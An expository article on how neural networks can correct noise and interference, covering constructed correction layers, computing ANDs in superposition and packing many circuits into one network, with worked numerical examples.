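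Failed connections are easier to correct than Gaussian noise because they leave the other copies of a value exact. The network keeps three copies of each value and takes the median, which four ReLUs can compute. If one connection fails and the copies are 2.7, 0 and 2.7, the median is still exactly 2.7, even though the values are not restricted to a fixed set. With repeated nesting and no other noise, this scheme works up to a failure rate of about 3.7%. Gaussian noise disturbs every copy, so the median is slightly wrong too. Interference in superposition is closer to Gaussian noise, since it slightly disturbs almost every reading.

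The construction uses the grid code to protect against Gaussian noise. Every value in the original network must come from a fixed list, and the noisy network stores each value as M phases. A group of noisy neurons replaces each original neuron.

The group first forms the weighted sum of its inputs, which it can do without decoding them because phases add. In the example above, position 3 has the remainders 0, 3, 3, 3 and position 5 has 2, 1, 0, 5. Adding them period by period and dropping whole periods gives 2, 0, 3, 1, which is the codeword for 8. This works only if the weights are whole numbers and the sum stays within the range the code can represent.

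The correction comes next. The decoder has one neuron for each permitted value x, which receives the total

cos 2π(x/λ₁ − φ₁) + cos 2π(x/λ₂ − φ₂) + … + cos 2π(x/λ_M − φ_M),

where φ₁ is the stored phase for period λ₁, and so on. For the correct value every term is close to 1, so the total grows in proportion to M. For a wrong value the terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel, which leaves a total of around √M. In the damaged example, position 8 scores 2.2 and its nearest rival, position 1, scores 1.5. The neurons that compute these sines, cosines and sums are noisy themselves, but their noise also grows only like √M. With enough phases, a simple threshold picks out the right neuron almost every time.

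Finally, the neuron that fires writes a new set of phases, which can be those of f(x) instead of x. The network then computes f and repairs the signal in the same step. For a NAND gate, 0 and a represent the bits 0 and 1, so the sum of the two inputs is 0, a or 2a. The encoder writes a in the first two cases and 0 in the last. This removes earlier errors, so the new phases carry only the noise of the neurons that produced them. But if the decoder picks a wrong neuron, the network writes a clean codeword for the wrong value, and no later step will detect the error.

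### The price and the threshold

The number of phases grows only like log(1/ε), as the bundle size does in von Neumann's design, but it grows exponentially with σ². By the formula for the NAND gate, a failure rate of one in a million takes about 110 phases when σ is 0.1 and about 34,000 when it is 0.2. Averaging four copies of each phase reduces a noise of 0.2 to 0.1, so roughly 440 neurons could store what otherwise takes 34,000. Averaging works best for reducing the noise to a level the decoder can handle, after which decoding can remove the rest.

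With unlimited connections per neuron and no failed connections, enough phases can overcome any amount of Gaussian noise. The threshold appears when the gate has a fixed size. Zlokapa and colleagues place their neural NAND gate inside Evans and Pippenger's formula construction, which succeeds as long as each gate fails less than about 8.9% of the time. The threshold is the combination of σ and p at which the neural gate fails at that rate. It is a lower bound on the noise that neurons can tolerate, since other designs might do better.

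Simulations with 10 periods and 3,000 copies of each phase, numbers of the size found in the brain, gave thresholds of about σ = 1.4 and p = 0.7. Measured values for biological neurons are around σ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, which is inside the reliable region.

Most of that tolerance comes from the copies. Phases run from 0 to 1, so a noise of 0.5 on a single neuron nearly obscures the signal, but averaging 3,000 independent copies reduces the noise to 0.009. In simulations by Zlokapa and colleagues, the tolerable σ grew with the square root of the number of copies, so the value of 1.4 depends on how many copies were used. The calculation also assumes that the noise is independent between copies. Recordings from rodents show noise correlations as high as 0.8 between grid cells whose lattices coincide. If all the copies had a correlation of 0.8, averaging any number of them would lower the noise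 by only about a tenth. Zlokapa and colleagues claim only that the observed codes could support arbitrarily reliable computation in theory. They say experiments are needed to tell whether the brain uses the codes that way.

### What a noisy network can't remember

Two theorems from the late 1990s set limits on networks that compute with continuous values and feed their output back into themselves. The task is to read a string of symbols of any length and decide whether it follows a rule. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can check some rules, such as whether the string begins with 0, but others, such as whether its brackets balance, need unlimited memory. A network with exact real numbers could in principle store unlimited information in the digits of a single activation.

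Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that any noise, however small, limits an analog network to the computational power of a finite automaton. Noise blurs nearby states together, so only finitely many can be told apart. If the noise is bounded and small enough, a network can still simulate any finite automaton, because it can correct the noise as rounding does. When the noise never exceeds half the distance between permitted values, the network always returns to the right value and can store it indefinitely.

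Gaussian noise has no such bound, and it limits networks much more severely. Maass and Sontag showed in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that no recurrent network with Gaussian noise can determine whether a string begins with 0, even if the designer chooses the network's size, its weights and the parameters of the noise. For long strings, the network's answer can depend only on a fixed number of symbols at the end.

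The proof generalises the decay of von Neumann's stored bit. Gaussian noise can move the network from any state to almost any other, so at each step there is some probability c, perhaps tiny, that the next state does not depend on the present one. If two copies of the network start with different symbols, one with a 0 and the other with a 1, and then receive the same input, the difference between their probability distributions is multiplied by at most 1 − c at each step. After enough steps, the difference is too small for the two copies to reliably give different answers.

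This result doesn't contradict the fault-tolerance theorem, because it concerns a network of fixed size reading strings of any length. The rounding chain also loses its value eventually, even at one failure per 1.7 million steps. A larger network can make c extremely small and retain information for correspondingly longer. A single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so this result would hardly constrain it even if interference were random.

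Maass and Sontag also have a positive result for networks without feedback. Any circuit of threshold gates has a noisy analog version with the same number of gates, which can be made as reliable as the designer likes by multiplying all the weights by a large factor, without adding redundancy. The noise enters before the activation function, which levels off at −1 and 1, so a strong enough signal outweighs the noise and produces an output close to one of those two levels. This method fails when the noise is on the neurons' outputs, as in the model of Zlokapa and colleagues, because larger weights then amplify the noise along with the signal. It also fails for interference, which grows along with the features that cause it.

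### Existence and training

A designer chose the weights in all these constructions, so they prove that reliable networks exist but do not show whether training would find one. The brain is some evidence that a code can arise without a designer. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) contrasts the engineered codes of quantum computing with neural codes shaped by evolution, development and learning. But those processes worked on neurons that were always noisy, while a language model's arithmetic is nearly exact. Experience with hardware faults also gives little reason to expect protection by default, since many artificial networks are fragile unless their architecture or training accounts for faults.

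A transformer is unlikely to learn the grid-code neuron, which needs sine functions, whole-number weights and a fixed list of values. A more serious problem is that the decoder temporarily assigns a separate neuron to every permitted value, and a layer in superposition has too few neurons to do the same for its features.

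## A constructed layer that removes interference

Hänni and colleagues found a way to correct features without giving each one its own neuron, provided that every feature is either present or absent. Their correction layer spreads each feature over a random set of neurons and rounds the neurons' values instead of the features' values. In the full construction, correction layers alternate with layers that compute.

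Here d is the width of a layer, m is the number of features it represents, and s is the largest number of features that can be active at once.

### What counts as a readable feature

Hänni and colleagues call a set of on-off features ε-linearly represented if each feature has a readout that stays within ε of the right answer, 0 or 1, on every permitted input. With ε = 0.1, the readout is always between −0.1 and 0.1 when the feature is absent, and between 0.9 and 1.1 when it is present. The toy models of 2022 met a looser standard, since their training only made the average error after a ReLU small.

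Linear separability is weaker still. It requires only that some linear readout is higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it, by however small a margin. Suppose the activations fill a square, with x and y each running from −1 to 1. Feature A is present when x is positive, and feature B when y is positive, so both are linearly separable. "A and B" is true at (0.001, 0.5) and false at (−0.001, 0.5), but a layer with finite weights can change its output only slightly over so short a distance. Since such pairs of points can be arbitrarily close together, no such layer can keep its output near 1 wherever "A and B" is true and near 0 wherever it is false.

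The paper states a stronger theorem, that the AND of two separable features may not be separable after another layer. Its example, this same square, does not quite prove this, because one layer can compute the smaller coordinate as x − ReLU(x − y), which is positive exactly when both coordinates are. The theorem does hold if B also counts y = 0 as positive. In either case, the outputs for true and false can be arbitrarily close, so separability does not guarantee a margin that later layers can use.

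A small ε avoids this problem. If u and v are the readings of A and B, a single neuron can compute ReLU(u + v − 1), which is 1 when both readings are exactly 1 and 0 for the other three combinations of 0s and 1s. If each reading is off by at most ε, the result is off by at most 2ε, so the AND is readable too.

### Computing the AND of every pair

The first part of the construction uses one layer to compute the AND of every pair of features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1 for each, and give it a bias of −1. The neuron's output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if the subset has no active features. One reads "A and B" by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

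Suppose the layer has 10,000 neurons and each subset contains any given feature with probability 0.1. A and B then share about 100 neurons. On an input with four active features, there are three cases:

| Active features | Average output of the shared neurons |
|---|---|
| A, B and two others | 1.2 |
| A and three others, but not B | 0.3 |
| Four others, neither A nor B | 0.06 |

In the first row, every shared neuron outputs at least 1, and the two other features add a little. In the second row, a shared neuron is active only if its subset contains one of the three others, and in the third row, only if it contains at least two of them. A threshold between 0.3 and 1.2 therefore gives the right answer on typical inputs. This design needs a fiftieth as many neurons as the one-per-pair design.

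A wider layer can use sparser subsets and still leave enough shared neurons for every pair. The paper sets the probability of a connection at log²m/√d, so a pair shares about log⁴m neurons at any width d. The fraction of those shared neurons that a given third feature also connects to falls as 1/√d. The width needed for an error of ε therefore grows as 1/ε² times a power of log m.

This version assumes that each feature arrives on its own input line. If the features arrive in superposition, the layer has to estimate them with readouts and then sum subsets of the estimates. Both operations are linear, so their matrices can be multiplied into one, and the network doesn't need m neurons to hold the estimates.

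Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random Gaussian weights also makes the AND of every pair of features readable. The readout for "A and B" adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. If only A and B are active, neurons with matching signs average 0.80 (for weights with a standard deviation of 1) and the others 0.33, because two weights with the same sign reinforce each other. If only A is active, both groups average 0.40 and cancel. Other active features weaken the signal, but a wide enough layer compensates. When the inputs are in superposition, the proof also requires all activation vectors to have nearly the same length, which two extra layers can ensure. Because even random weights make ANDs readable, a probe may find ANDs that the network never uses.

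These results give only rates of growth. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out the constants for a simpler design that compresses the stored features but gives every pair its own threshold unit. For a million features with 20 active, its formulas give a width of about 3,200 to 5,400 dimensions for reading all 500 billion pairs, depending on where the thresholds lie and what counts as success. Keeping the average number of wrong answers near zero takes more dimensions than making all answers right with high probability, because one badly read feature can cause errors in many of the pairs that contain it, so even a rare failure adds many errors to the average. The compressed features therefore fit in realistic widths, but the design saves no neurons because each pair still needs its own unit.

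### Why chained layers need correction

A single layer can compute a shallow logical circuit by using ANDs of more than two features, but the width it needs grows exponentially with the circuit's depth. For deep circuits, using one network layer per circuit layer takes fewer neurons. Any gate with two inputs is a weighted sum of the inputs, their AND and a constant. For example, "A or B" equals A + B − (A and B). A layer that makes the ANDs readable therefore makes every such gate readable.

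Errors now pass from layer to layer. An AND neuron can double the error of its inputs, so in the worst case errors grow exponentially. Errors of opposite sign would partly cancel, so the paper describes the exponential growth as potential. Without correction, however, the paper cannot guarantee anything for deep circuits.

Better linear readouts would not solve the problem. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) considers any set of linear readouts that each return 1 when only their own feature is active. If the features far outnumber the d dimensions, at least one readout must return a value of magnitude at least about 1/√d when only a single other feature is active. The correction therefore has to be nonlinear, as it was for faulty gates.

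### The correction layer, step by step

The correction layer receives an activation vector from which every feature can be read, but with some error. Its output should represent the same features with less error. For example, a layer might have a million neurons and 1.5 million features, with at most four features active at once and readings that are typically off by 0.003.

The layer first reads every feature. This gives 1.5 million numbers, all close to 0 or 1.

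It then writes each reading to a random set of neurons. A feature connects to each neuron with probability 1/√(ds), here 1 in 2,000. Each feature therefore connects to about 500 neurons, and each neuron receives about 750 features. Every connection has a random sign, +1 or −1. Reading and writing are both linear, so they merge into one matrix, as in the AND network.

If the readings were perfect, each neuron's sum would be a whole number, 0 for most neurons and +1 or −1 for those that belong to one active feature. The actual readings add 750 errors of about 0.003 each to every sum. If all the errors had the same sign, they would total about 2.25, which is larger than the signal. With random signs they mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.003 × √750, or about 0.08.

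The third step rounds each sum to the nearest whole number. The basic building block is

step(x) = 3[ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)],

which is 0 up to x = 1/3, rises to 1 at x = 2/3 and stays there.

| x | ReLU(x − 1/3) | ReLU(x − 2/3) | step(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.587 | 0.253 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two values move exactly to their correct levels. The third stays at 0.5 because it is equally far from both levels. Around that point the slope is 3, so 0.4 moves down to 0.2 and 0.6 moves up to 0.8. Von Neumann's restoring organ has a similar curve, but this one is perfectly flat near each level, so it completely removes any error smaller than 1/3.

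Shifted copies of the step form a staircase with levels at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The staircase takes eight ReLUs per sum, so the layer in the example contains eight million ReLUs, although its input and output have only a million dimensions.

Finally, the next layer reads each feature by averaging its 500 neurons, after flipping those with a negative sign. A present feature reads about 1. An absent feature should read 0, but on average one of its 500 neurons also belongs to one of the four active features, so the reading is typically off by 1/500, or 0.002, down from 0.003 before the correction layer.

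The remaining 0.002 is interference from the new random code and is unrelated to the original error. Its size is about √(s/d). A second correction layer would remove it but introduce new interference of the same size. Correction therefore returns the error to a fixed level after each computation but cannot reduce it to zero.

### How the correction can fail

The proof in the paper's appendix has to exclude two kinds of failure, excess interference and collisions.

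Excess interference occurs when the incoming errors shift a neuron's sum by more than 1/3, because the staircase may then move the sum towards the wrong whole number. In the example, 1/3 is about four times the typical shift of 0.08, so only about 50 of the million neurons are at risk on a given input. With s fixed, each neuron receives about m/√d readings. If each reading has an error of ε, the total error is about ε√m/d^(1/4), which must be well below 1/3. Interference in d dimensions starts at about 1/√d, and substituting this for ε gives the construction's limit on the number of features, m < d^1.5, leaving out constants and logarithms.

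A collision occurs when several active features share a neuron. Two features cause no error at the rounding step, because their contributions add to −2, 0 or 2, all levels of the staircase. Three features with the same sign give 3 or −3, which the staircase reduces to 2 or −2. The expected number of neurons with three active features is at most about s^1.5/√d, which is less than 0.01 in the example. The proof assumes that s is smaller than d^(1/3), so that such collisions add no more error than the ordinary overlaps between features.

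If neither failure occurs, each neuron outputs exactly what it would have with perfect readings. The proof then only has to bound the interference of the new code, which is at most about log d × √(s/d).

The probabilities in this argument come from the random choice of connections and signs, which the designer makes once, when building the network. For any particular input, the chance that the chosen weights fail is negligible, meaning it falls faster than any power of 1/m. This holds even if an adversary picks the input, as long as they pick it before the designer chooses the weights. If s is constant, there are few enough possible inputs that some choice of weights works on all of them.

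### Deep circuits

By the paper's Lemma 7, if a layer of width d represents up to about d^1.5 on-off features, few enough of them are active, and the incoming error is at most about 1/√d, then one correction layer reduces the error by a factor that is a power of log d, except with negligible probability. The limits on the number of features and the incoming error omit logarithmic factors.

Theorem 8 applies this to whole circuits. Suppose a circuit has m gates in each layer, its depth is at most a power of m, and at most s of its values are on in any layer. A network about m^(2/3) × s² wide, again ignoring logarithmic factors, can reproduce its output. The network is twice as deep as the circuit because a correction layer follows each computing layer. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit stays this sparse. The depth can be so large because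 failure probabilities that are negligible in this sense stay negligible when added up over a polynomial number of layers. With ten active values, m^(2/3) × s² is less than m only when m exceeds a million.

Shi and colleagues caution that the argument for deep circuits is a proof sketch and that its supporting material is still a draft. The correction layer has a fuller proof, and the simple count above supports its exponent.

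The paper is inconsistent about the width of the AND network for inputs in superposition. The abstract gives m^(2/3), while Theorem 2 gives √m/ε². In the appendix, √m applies to the one-layer network that computes all pairs, and the exponent 2/3 comes from the correction layer, since m = d^1.5 means d = m^(2/3). The abstract's figure therefore fits the deep circuits rather than the one-layer result. However, the AND network with random subsets would also be subject to the 2/3 limit, because each of its neurons adds up about m/√d imperfect readings. The version with Gaussian weights avoids this limit because it doesn't estimate the features one by one, and it works when m is any fixed power of d.

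### Correction by thresholds

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, pursued a similar goal with a different method. Their network computes a given list of M pairwise ANDs, with both inputs and outputs in superposition, and the basic version allows two active inputs. The network assigns each output a "channel", a random set of neurons that overlaps with other channels. Both inputs of an AND send their signals to its channel, where a bias of −1 and a ReLU leave a signal only if both inputs are active. The network then averages over each channel and encodes the results in a new random code.

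Noise enters this process in two places. The readings of the inputs are imperfect, as in any superposed code. In addition, two active inputs may meet by chance on neurons outside their shared channel, which weakly activates other outputs. Adler and Shavit show that a wide enough layer keeps both kinds of noise below any chosen constant, so that thresholds can remove them. One threshold consists of two operations:

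y = ReLU(x − ¼), followed by 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y).

Any x up to ¼ becomes exactly 0, and any x of ¾ or more becomes exactly 1. If every coordinate that should be 0 is at most ¼ and every coordinate that should be 1 is at least ¾, the next layer receives a perfect codeword, so errors do not accumulate at any depth. As in the correction layer, the network applies the threshold to its neurons, because there are too many features to apply it to each one.

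Channels suit inputs that affect few outputs. An input used in very many ANDs would spread its signal over too many neurons, so the algorithm gives such inputs reusable random codes instead, much like the subsets in the AND network above. The designer can test the finished network on every pair of inputs and redraw the random codes until no pair fails.

The construction needs on the order of √M × log M neurons. For a million ANDs, this is about 14,000, compared with 10,000 for M^(2/3). Both figures leave out constants, and the second also leaves out logarithms, so we cannot tell from them which construction is smaller at this size. The constructions differ more clearly in how their width grows with s, the number of active inputs. Adler and Shavit make many copies of the problem, each with a random half of the inputs, so that each pair of active inputs appears without the other active inputs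 in at least one copy. This multiplies the width by about s × 2^s × log m. At s = 10, the first two factors multiply to about 10,000, while the corresponding factor in Theorem 8 is s² = 100.

Adler and Shavit also proved a lower bound on network size. A list of M ANDs can appear in M! orders, and an architecture that can compute the list in any order needs different parameters for almost every order. The parameters must therefore contain at least about log₂(M!) bits, which grows like M log M. For a million ANDs, that is about 18.5 million bits, and a single square matrix with eight bits per weight would have to be at least 1,520 wide to hold them. With a constant number of layers and bits per weight, the network needs on the order of √(M log M) neurons, so the construction is close to the best possible. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n such features, although they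 can represent exponentially many.

The bound still holds if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed share of the test inputs, as long as that share is below one half. The proof chooses a set of orders that differ from one another on so many inputs that a faulty network's answers are still closest to those of the right order. The orders are therefore codewords of an error-correcting code.

The AND networks of Hänni and colleagues make far more than d² ANDs readable with d neurons, but they don't violate this bound. Shi and colleagues explain that the bound applies when a network must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs. The AND of every pair is one fixed function, so the parameters don't have to specify which pairs matter. The bound limits what an architecture can learn to do, but does not show that a particular trained network needs that many parameters.

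### How far the constructions reach

All these constructions assume on-off features, and the correction layer requires them. A feature of strength 0.3 would disappear at the rounding step, and one of strength 0.5 would place its neurons on the steepest part of the staircase, where noise triples. A network could represent a graded quantity as several on-off features, one for each range of values, but it could not represent the values in between. Hänni and colleagues list features with more than two values as an open problem. They also say that real features may not all be sparse, and that their whole view of neural computation might be confused.

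The factors in the asymptotic statements can also be large. According to Shi and colleagues, the factor log⁸m in the width of the AND network is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. If we take the formula literally, an error of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, and the layer becomes five times as wide as one with a separate neuron for each pair. The worked example with 10,000 neurons shows that the method works at much smaller sizes than the guarantee covers.

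A more serious difficulty is that the correction layer can correct too few features at realistic widths. It can correct roughly d^1.5/(81√s) features, assuming that the incoming error is no larger than the code's own interference, √(s/d), and that 1/3 must be at least three standard deviations from zero at each neuron. With four active features and a width of 4,096, that is about 1,600, fewer than the number of dimensions. The layer can correct more features than there are dimensions only at widths above about 26,000, or 130,000 if 20 features are active. A model of ordinary size therefore could not use this design to correct features in superposition, although other designs might work at smaller widths.

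The networks in both papers are also plain stacks of layers, each of which replaces the activations with a new code. A transformer's residual stream keeps the old activations, so a correction layer would have to add the difference between the clean and noisy versions.

Neither paper shows that training would produce a correction layer. The result on random weights makes it plausible that networks compute many ANDs in superposition, since they can do so before any training. Adler and Shavit also cite their later work with Dan Alistarh, which found the channel technique in small networks after ordinary training. Correction has stricter requirements than either of these, because its weights have to match the code that the previous layer uses, and groups of ReLUs have to form steps at the right heights. Random weights won't meet these requirements, so experiments would have to test whether gradient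 descent finds weights that do, for example by training a small network to denoise its inputs.

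## A constructed network that runs many circuits at once

The correction layer works only for on-off features. Other constructions pack many small networks, called circuits, into one large network and limit the interference between them without rounding their values.

In this section, T is the number of circuits and z is the number that a single input activates. Each circuit is d neurons wide, and the large network is D neurons wide. Since Td is larger than D, the circuits have to share neurons.

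### The first version and its error

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) proposed the first design in *Circuits in Superposition*. It gives each circuit a random subspace of a shared residual stream and copies each of the circuit's neurons onto several neurons of the large network. If another active circuit disturbs a few of the copies, the average over all the copies stays nearly right. They concluded that the large network needs about z times as many weights as all the circuits combined, ignoring logarithmic factors.

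They assumed that every circuit's values were nearly right in one layer and tried to show that the values would be nearly right in the next. A commenter on *Circuits in Superposition* calculated the same noise for a single layer but found that it grew too much over several. The post now has a note, dated August 2025, that some of its mathematics was wrong, though the main conclusions change little. Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq had published a corrected construction two months earlier, in *Circuits in Superposition 2*.

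### How the circuits share neurons

The corrected network is a plain stack of layers, as deep as the circuits. Each layer's D neurons form d groups. The first group holds the first neuron of every circuit, the second holds the second, and so on. This arrangement ensures that neurons of the same circuit, which tend to be active together, never share a network neuron.

Each circuit neuron has S copies within its group, and two circuits may share at most one copy. Linsefors and Bushnaq achieve this by spacing each circuit's copies evenly and using prime numbers to choose the spacings. With three copies, for example, one circuit could use positions 0, 5 and 10 and another 0, 7 and 14, which overlap only at 0.

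In each layer, the network reads each circuit's values by averaging over their copies, multiplies them by that circuit's weights, and writes the results to the circuit's copies in the next layer. The steps before the ReLU are all linear, so one weight matrix can do them for all T circuits at once. That matrix is a sum of T parts, one for each circuit, all of which are present on every input.

For example, a network of width 4,000 might hold 4,000 circuits of width 4, with two circuits active and eight copies of each circuit neuron. Each group then has 1,000 neurons, and each neuron serves 32 circuits. The probability that two given circuits overlap is about 8 × 8/1,000, or 6.4%. If they do, the reading of one contains an eighth of the other's activations.

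### Three sources of error

The first source of error is embedding overlap, the direct leak between circuits that share neurons. If an active circuit's signal has strength 1, its leak into another circuit has a mean square of 0.064 × (1/8)², or 0.001, which equals d/D. The number of copies cancels out because more copies make overlaps more frequent but weaker. With two active circuits, the typical error in an idle circuit is √0.002, or about 0.045. An active circuit receives a leak only from the other active one, so its error is about 0.032.

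Extra copies help in the worst case. An idle circuit that overlaps with both active circuits receives at most 2/8 of the signal, and with more copies it would receive less.

The second and largest source is propagation, in which errors from one layer pass through the circuits' weights into the next.

Finally, interference can switch a network neuron's ReLU on when the circuit by itself would have left it off, or the reverse. This adds nothing to the estimate, because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, and the first two terms already count the full disturbance to the input.

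### How a leak returns as noise

In the first layer of the example, each of the two active circuits overlaps with about 256 others, so roughly 512 idle circuits read an eighth of an active circuit's signal where they should read zero. In the second layer, the network multiplies these false readings by the idle circuits' weights and writes the results to the idle circuits' copies. About 33 of the 512 idle circuits overlap with any given active circuit in this layer, and each contributes 1/64. If the weights of different circuits are unrelated, these contributions have random signs and add up to about √33/64, or 0.09, which is almost three times the direct leak between the two active circuits.

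The first layer avoids this noise because the designer can choose how to write the inputs. Each circuit's first result can go straight to the right neurons without passing through the weights of idle circuits. Later layers must use the previous layer's output, including its leaks.

How the errors change after the second layer depends on the idle circuits. If idle circuits passed their errors on freely, every circuit would have an error of about 0.09, and in the next layer it would receive an eighth of the error of each of its 256 neighbours. With random signs, these contributions would add up to √256/8 = 2 times the previous error. In general, the factor is √(Td/D).

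Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore require every idle circuit to be robust to noise. A small disturbance in one layer must leave the circuit's neurons at exactly zero in the next. A negative bias can ensure this. Noise can then pass only through neurons that belong to an active circuit, which in the example are at most 64 of the 4,000. Idle circuits still receive a new leak of about 0.045 at every layer, but almost no noise carries over from earlier layers.

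Active circuits do keep the errors they inherit, because their neurons have to let the signal through. Each layer adds about zTd²/D² to the mean square error, here 0.008, so the typical error at layer l is

√((l − 1) × zTd²/D²).

| Layer | Typical error if idle circuits pass noise on | Typical error if idle circuits stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
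| 10 | 23 | 0.27 |

The middle column includes only the doubling, not fresh leaks. In the last column, the error grows as the square root of depth and reaches about 0.5 at layer 32.

The construction thus removes stray activations from idle circuits but does not correct errors in active ones. If an active circuit has a value of 0.8 when it should have 0.7, it continues with 0.8. Keeping idle circuits silent reduces g, the factor by which a layer multiplies incoming error, from 2 to 1. The rounding layer of Hänni and colleagues brings g below 1, but only for on-off features.

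The calculation also assumes that circuits which overlap in one layer are no more likely than others to overlap in the next, so the construction reshuffles the assignment of neurons at every layer. Without reshuffling, an active circuit would add noise to its 256 neighbours and then overlap with the same 256 in the next layer. All of them would pass noise back to it, instead of about 16. By the same count as before, the error at layer 2 would be about 0.26 instead of 0.09.

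### Computing capacity and storage capacity

The typical error is small only if zTd²/D² is small. A designer may also want every circuit to work on every input, which is harder to achieve. In the example, about eight million pairs of circuits could be active, and either circuit in a pair could go wrong, which gives 16 million possible errors. If the errors behave like draws from a normal distribution, the largest of 16 million is about 5.8 times the typical one. The worst error at layer 2 is then about 0.5, compared with a typical error of 0.09.

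The square of that factor grows roughly like z log T. The worst error is therefore small only if z²d²T log T/D² is small, so the number of circuits that fit is about

T = D²/(z²d²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. For the widths in the example, this gives 250,000 circuits.

A layer can store the values of far more circuits than it can run. *Circuits in Superposition 2* estimates that a layer of width D can hold about e^(D/(8zd))/d circuits if it only has to store the d values of each, which here is about 3 × 10²⁶ circuits. In storage, only active circuits interfere with one another, so the total number stored matters only through rare coincidences. In computation, every idle circuit can pass leaked signal back as noise, so the error grows with the square root of T.

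The formula for computing capacity also agrees with a count of weights. A circuit has d² weights per layer and the network has D², so when one circuit is active, the limit is about one network weight per circuit weight. Adler and Shavit's lower bound for logical functions has nearly the same form, since it also allows the number of computations to grow almost as fast as the square of the width.

### A test with rotations

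Linsefors and Bushnaq then built such a network by hand in *Rotations in Superposition*. It had 1,000 neurons per layer and ran 557 circuits of width 4, more than twice the 250 that would fit without sharing neurons. Each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector five times by its own fixed angle, but only when the circuit was active.

A plain rotation would not have worked, since it turns a small stray vector into another of the same length and so never falls silent. Each circuit therefore uses two of its four neurons for an "on-indicator" α, which should be 1 in an active circuit and 0 in an idle one. The other two neurons handle the vector. If r is one coordinate of the rotated vector, between −1 and 1, the circuit computes

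ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α,

which equals r when α is 1 and 0 when α is 0. The indicator renews itself at every layer:

new α = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

This is exactly 0 for any α up to 0.25 and exactly 1 for any α of 0.75 or more, so the circuits correct errors in their indicators but not in their vectors.

The test exposed two problems with the theory. All the circuits compute their indicators in the same way, so their weights are correlated, and leaks through the common part would add up instead of cancelling. Linsefors and Bushnaq solved this by separating the average weights from each circuit's deviations and spreading the average over the network with balanced positive and negative connections. They also found that the earlier construction relied on an unstated assumption that active circuits do not amplify their own noise. Rotations satisfy this assumption because they preserve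 length.

The vectors had length 1, so guessing zero would give an error of 1. The average circuit's error stayed below 1 for the first four rotations with one active circuit, and for the first three with up to three active circuits. The worst cases were much less reliable. With one active circuit, all 557 circuits had errors below 1 for the first two rotations. With two active, they did so only for the first rotation, and with three, at least one circuit had an error of 1 or more on some input at the first rotation.

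These errors are larger than the theory predicts. For one active circuit, the formula adapted to these rotations gives a typical error of about 0.17 at the fifth rotation, but the measured error had reached at least 1. *Rotations in Superposition* attributes the gap to what it calls a "seizure". Once noise pushes the indicator of an idle circuit above 0.25, some of that circuit's neurons switch on and let more noise through, which then disturbs the indicators of other circuits. The formula is valid only until this happens.

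According to a reply to comments on the post, the theory holds for values of Td²/D² below about 0.004. At a width of 1,000 and with circuits of width 4, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing. The example with 4,000 circuits is at this limit, and the 250,000 circuits from the capacity formula are about 60 times over it. In wider networks, the limit exceeds the number of circuits that fit without sharing, because the limit grows with D² while that number grows only in proportion to D.

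Extra layers that only clean up errors might keep the rotations stable for longer. Linsefors and Bushnaq did not add any, partly because of the resources they would use and partly because this kind of cleanup requires a discrete set of permitted values. The indicators have such a set, but the vectors would have one only if the circuits were limited to a fixed list of angles.

Alex Gibson commented that the bottleneck is knowing reliably which circuits should be active, and suggested giving more neurons to the indicators. Gibson also suggested recording the active circuits early, before noise builds up, and preserving that record. The reply was that copying the indicators from the input would prevent their seizures in this task, because the same circuits stay active throughout. In a real network, however, which circuits are active in later layers probably depends on what earlier layers compute.

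### A construction without error

Gibson then built a network that has no error when only one circuit is active, out of distrust for any design that allows noise in its intermediate layers. A neural network can amplify a small disturbance enormously, so a guarantee that covers all small disturbances tends to involve very large constants, and a formula that omits those constants is of little use for a network of a given size. Gibson prefers designs that work perfectly with some probability and fail completely otherwise.

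The construction divides the D neurons into blocks of d neurons and gives each circuit an ordered pair of blocks, i and j, as its address. The input arrives in block i, and some extra neurons hold the address.

In the first layer, the extra neurons apply a huge negative bias to every block except j, so no other block can fire. Block j receives the input through the weights that lead from block i to block j. No other circuit uses these weights in that layer, so the designer can set them to the circuit's first-layer weights. The next layer sends the result from j back to i through another set of weights, which hold the circuit's second layer, and the signal keeps alternating between the two blocks.

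Because D/d blocks form (D/d)² ordered pairs, the network can hold exactly D²/d² circuits. For example, 1,024 neurons in blocks of eight can run any one of 16,384 circuits. The addresses take 135 extra neurons, and loading and unloading the blocks takes two extra layers. Gibson tested an earlier version of the same size, with 256 extra neurons, on one-layer circuits. The output has the same format as the input, so further layers can follow in the same way.

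A network's weights can therefore hold D²/d² circuits without any noise when only one circuit is active. The method does not extend directly to two active circuits, because each would silence the other's block. It also avoids the hardest part of the problem because the input already specifies which circuit to run, whereas a language model would have to compute that from features in superposition.

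### What the construction predicts about trained networks

Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively predict that if trained networks compute in superposition over several layers, each circuit will use only a small share of the neurons. The neurons of an active circuit have to pass signal, and any connection that passes signal also passes noise. If every circuit used most of the neurons, a single active circuit would let noise from all the others into most of the layer. Preliminary training runs in the same post give the prediction some support. It could fail if a network has some other way to remove noise, and Linsefors and Bushnaq did not investigate whether a transformer's normalisation steps or attention mechanism could do so.

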